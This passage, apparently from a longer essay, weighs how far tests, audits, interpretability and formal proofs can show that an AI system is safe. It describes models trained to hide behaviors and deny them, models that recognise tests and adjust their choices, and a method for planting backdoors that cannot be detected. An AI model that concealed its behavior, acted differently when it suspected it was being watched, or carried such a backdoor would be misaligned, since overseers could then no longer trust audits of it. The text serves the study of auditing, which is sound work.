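In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They prepared 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to some country, and trained them not to admit these behaviors. The investigator, a small Claude model, examined each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

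With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best tool, which worked entirely from outside the network, raised this to 58 percent. The tool had a second model write many varied openings of texts, which the model under investigation continued without the usual chat format. Tools that worked inside the network did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, but on others they either made no difference or lowered it. One of them, which changed the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

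Results depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behavior. When it had learned the behavior from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. When it had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the same tool did little better than plain chat. Nobody knows which of these cases a naturally acquired behavior would resemble.

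Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence and still not help the investigator, which in this study was an AI model. The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, failed to separate useful output from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools, and this one was far from the strongest model available.

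We can use such success rates to work out how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that the audit finds such behaviors 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5 percent

With plain chat's 35.5 percent success rate, it would be 6.7 percent. Even the better audit only cuts our suspicion by about half. Real audits are likely to be less informative, because false alarms occur. The investigator in *AuditBench* always had to make ten guesses and every model had a hidden behavior, so the test didn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

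### Information that a network holds but does not use

Researchers often inspect a network with a probe, a simple formula trained to read some fact from the network's activations. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the positions of all the chess pieces from inside their models. An accurate probe would not by itself show that the model represents where the pieces are and uses this to choose legal moves.

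One test used an adversary that chose moves to make the probe as wrong as possible. If the models relied on the board that the probe was reading, this should have led to illegal moves. The attack was weak, and against some models it caused fewer illegal moves than letting the model play the moves it ranked highest for both sides. Even when the attack worked, the probe's errors usually didn't explain the illegal moves. For the model trained on human games, the illegal move would have been legal on the probe's board in only 19 percent of cases. In the other 81 percent, the model played a move that was illegal even on the probe's board.

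The researchers also trained some models to report the board and predict moves at the same time, hoping that this would improve both. The joint training made almost no difference to how many illegal moves an adversary could cause. They conclude that in most of the models, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in choosing the next move.

That may go slightly too far. The probes read only the last layer, and a network might use the position of the pieces in earlier layers and just carry a copy of it to the end. Previous studies of a similar model for the board game Othello did find that changing the model's internal board changed its moves. Still, anyone who relies on a probe should check how changing the activations it reads affects the agent's behavior.

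### Whether single neurons are readable

Most work on the inside of language models has avoided studying neurons, the units that each compute one number, because many of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they store many concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into cleaner features. In *AuditBench*, these features helped the investigator little.

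Several studies in 2026 questioned the reason for avoiding neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's computation takes about as few neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these outputs in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

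Two more detailed studies followed in November:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a judge could tell a passage that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Over many cases its role can still be mixed. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

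These findings make inspection look more promising than it did a year earlier, but a network may still be hard to understand as a whole even if its individual parts are readable. The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict almost as well as they do with all their neurons. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. If 3 percent of those 286,000 neurons were not understood, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would contribute to each token.

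The evidence for the descriptions also comes from tests. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time on sampled text shows that a description works in typical cases, but a worst-case guarantee depends on the rare ones. Someone labeling KataGo's channels before 2022 might have found one that tracks how many liberties a group has. After checking it on thousands of ordinary positions, they could have correctly described it as accurate in nearly all of them and still missed the ring flaw, which would have been in the exceptions.

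### Where inspection already helps

Comparing two versions of a network is easier than understanding a single network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviors the training had added. They also examined models developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a tester who only asked questions could easily have concluded that it was gone.

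This approach requires an earlier version without the problem. KataGo had no such version before 2022, because its weakness came from ordinary training rather than from something added at the end.

Inspection can also reveal whether a model suspects a test when it doesn't write that it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and in 43 percent of them a judge found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema objects that the report includes little information about whether this suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which readers need to know to correct the test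 results. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators will need access to the inside of models for this reason, partly so they can change a model's activations during a test and see how its behavior responds.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward uses of this kind. For years its main aim was to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. This includes watching for bad intentions that a model doesn't state and finding the causes of incidents. The KataGo study was an investigation of the second type, in which the question is much narrower because the failure is already known.

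### Proving how a network behaves

A formal proof would cover every input in a stated range, which neither tests nor readable neurons can do. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For example, they proved that a network never gives a certain kind of advice when the other aircraft is far away. Each network had 300 neurons that either pass their input on or output zero, so there are 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of states to rule out in principle. The method avoids checking most of them, but the number it must check in the worst case still grows very quickly with the size of the network.

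Later tools can handle much larger networks, mostly to prove that small changes to one particular input won't change the output. KataGo's network at the time of the attack computed about 92,000 numbers in each of roughly 40 layers. A useful proof about it would also have to cover an enormous range of positions, not just small variations on one, and include the search the program runs before each move.

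Even with unlimited computing power for the proof, someone has to write down what to prove. "The network never advises a turn toward the other aircraft" is precise, but "the program never throws away a won game" requires a definition of a won game, and nobody can compute which positions are won on a full-size board. A narrower statement is possible, such as "the network always counts a group's liberties correctly." Proving it would have ruled out the error Wu suspects, but people would probably have thought to state it only after seeing the attack.

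Cryptography sets a different kind of limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in a network. Using a secret key, the developer can slightly alter any input so that the network gives the answer they want.

The first method works for any network. It adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, like those used to prove who sent an electronic message. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester who can only run inputs through the network has practically no chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor. Someone who read the weights might notice the extra component.

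The second method hides the backdoor even from people who can inspect the network. Some training methods set some of the network's weights at random and never change them. The dishonest developer chooses these weights to contain a hidden pattern, but they look random to anyone without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for distinguishing them from truly random weights, even with the complete weights and training data, would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

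These results rule out a general inspection method guaranteed to find every planted flaw in a reasonable time. They don't show that accidental flaws are equally well hidden. Nobody designed KataGo's weakness to escape notice, and the second method applies only to certain simple types of network. It may be possible to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this can be done for some restricted classes of problem.

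### Matching the evidence to the promise

A developer whose agent has passed 100,000 tests without a failure can lower the upper limit on its failure rate from 0.003 to 0.0015 percent by running another 100,000 without a failure. The extra tests are worth paying for if the agent will meet the same mix of situations after release and even very rare failures would do serious harm. If other people can influence the situations, the money is better spent on an adversary that searches for ways to make the agent fail. Looking inside the network is most useful when the developer has a specific failure to explain, an earlier version to compare, or a reason to think that the agent recognizes tests.

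| Evidence | What it supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| n clean random tests | A failure rate of at most about 3/n in the same mix of situations | One trial per test, so three million for a limit of one in a million |
| An adversary that succeeds | Proof that the worst case is at least this bad | A quick search in chess, 2,223 GPU-days for the ring attack in Go |
| An adversary that fails | Some evidence that this kind of attack, with this budget, doesn't work | The same, plus the cost of trying other attacks |
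| A failed consistency check | Proof that at least one of two answers is wrong | Two questions, and a rule that connects the answers |
| Changing conditions one at a time | Which conditions make a behavior more or less common | More than 600,000 tests for 12 factors and 23 models |
| Inspection after a known failure | A likely location for the error and ideas for repairing it | Access to activations, and carefully matched examples |
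| An audit that finds nothing | A modest reduction in suspicion, by about half at a 58 percent detection rate | Many runs, plus models with planted behaviors to measure the detection rate |
| A formal proof | The stated property, for every input that the proof covers | A precise definition of the property, and computation that can grow very quickly with the network |
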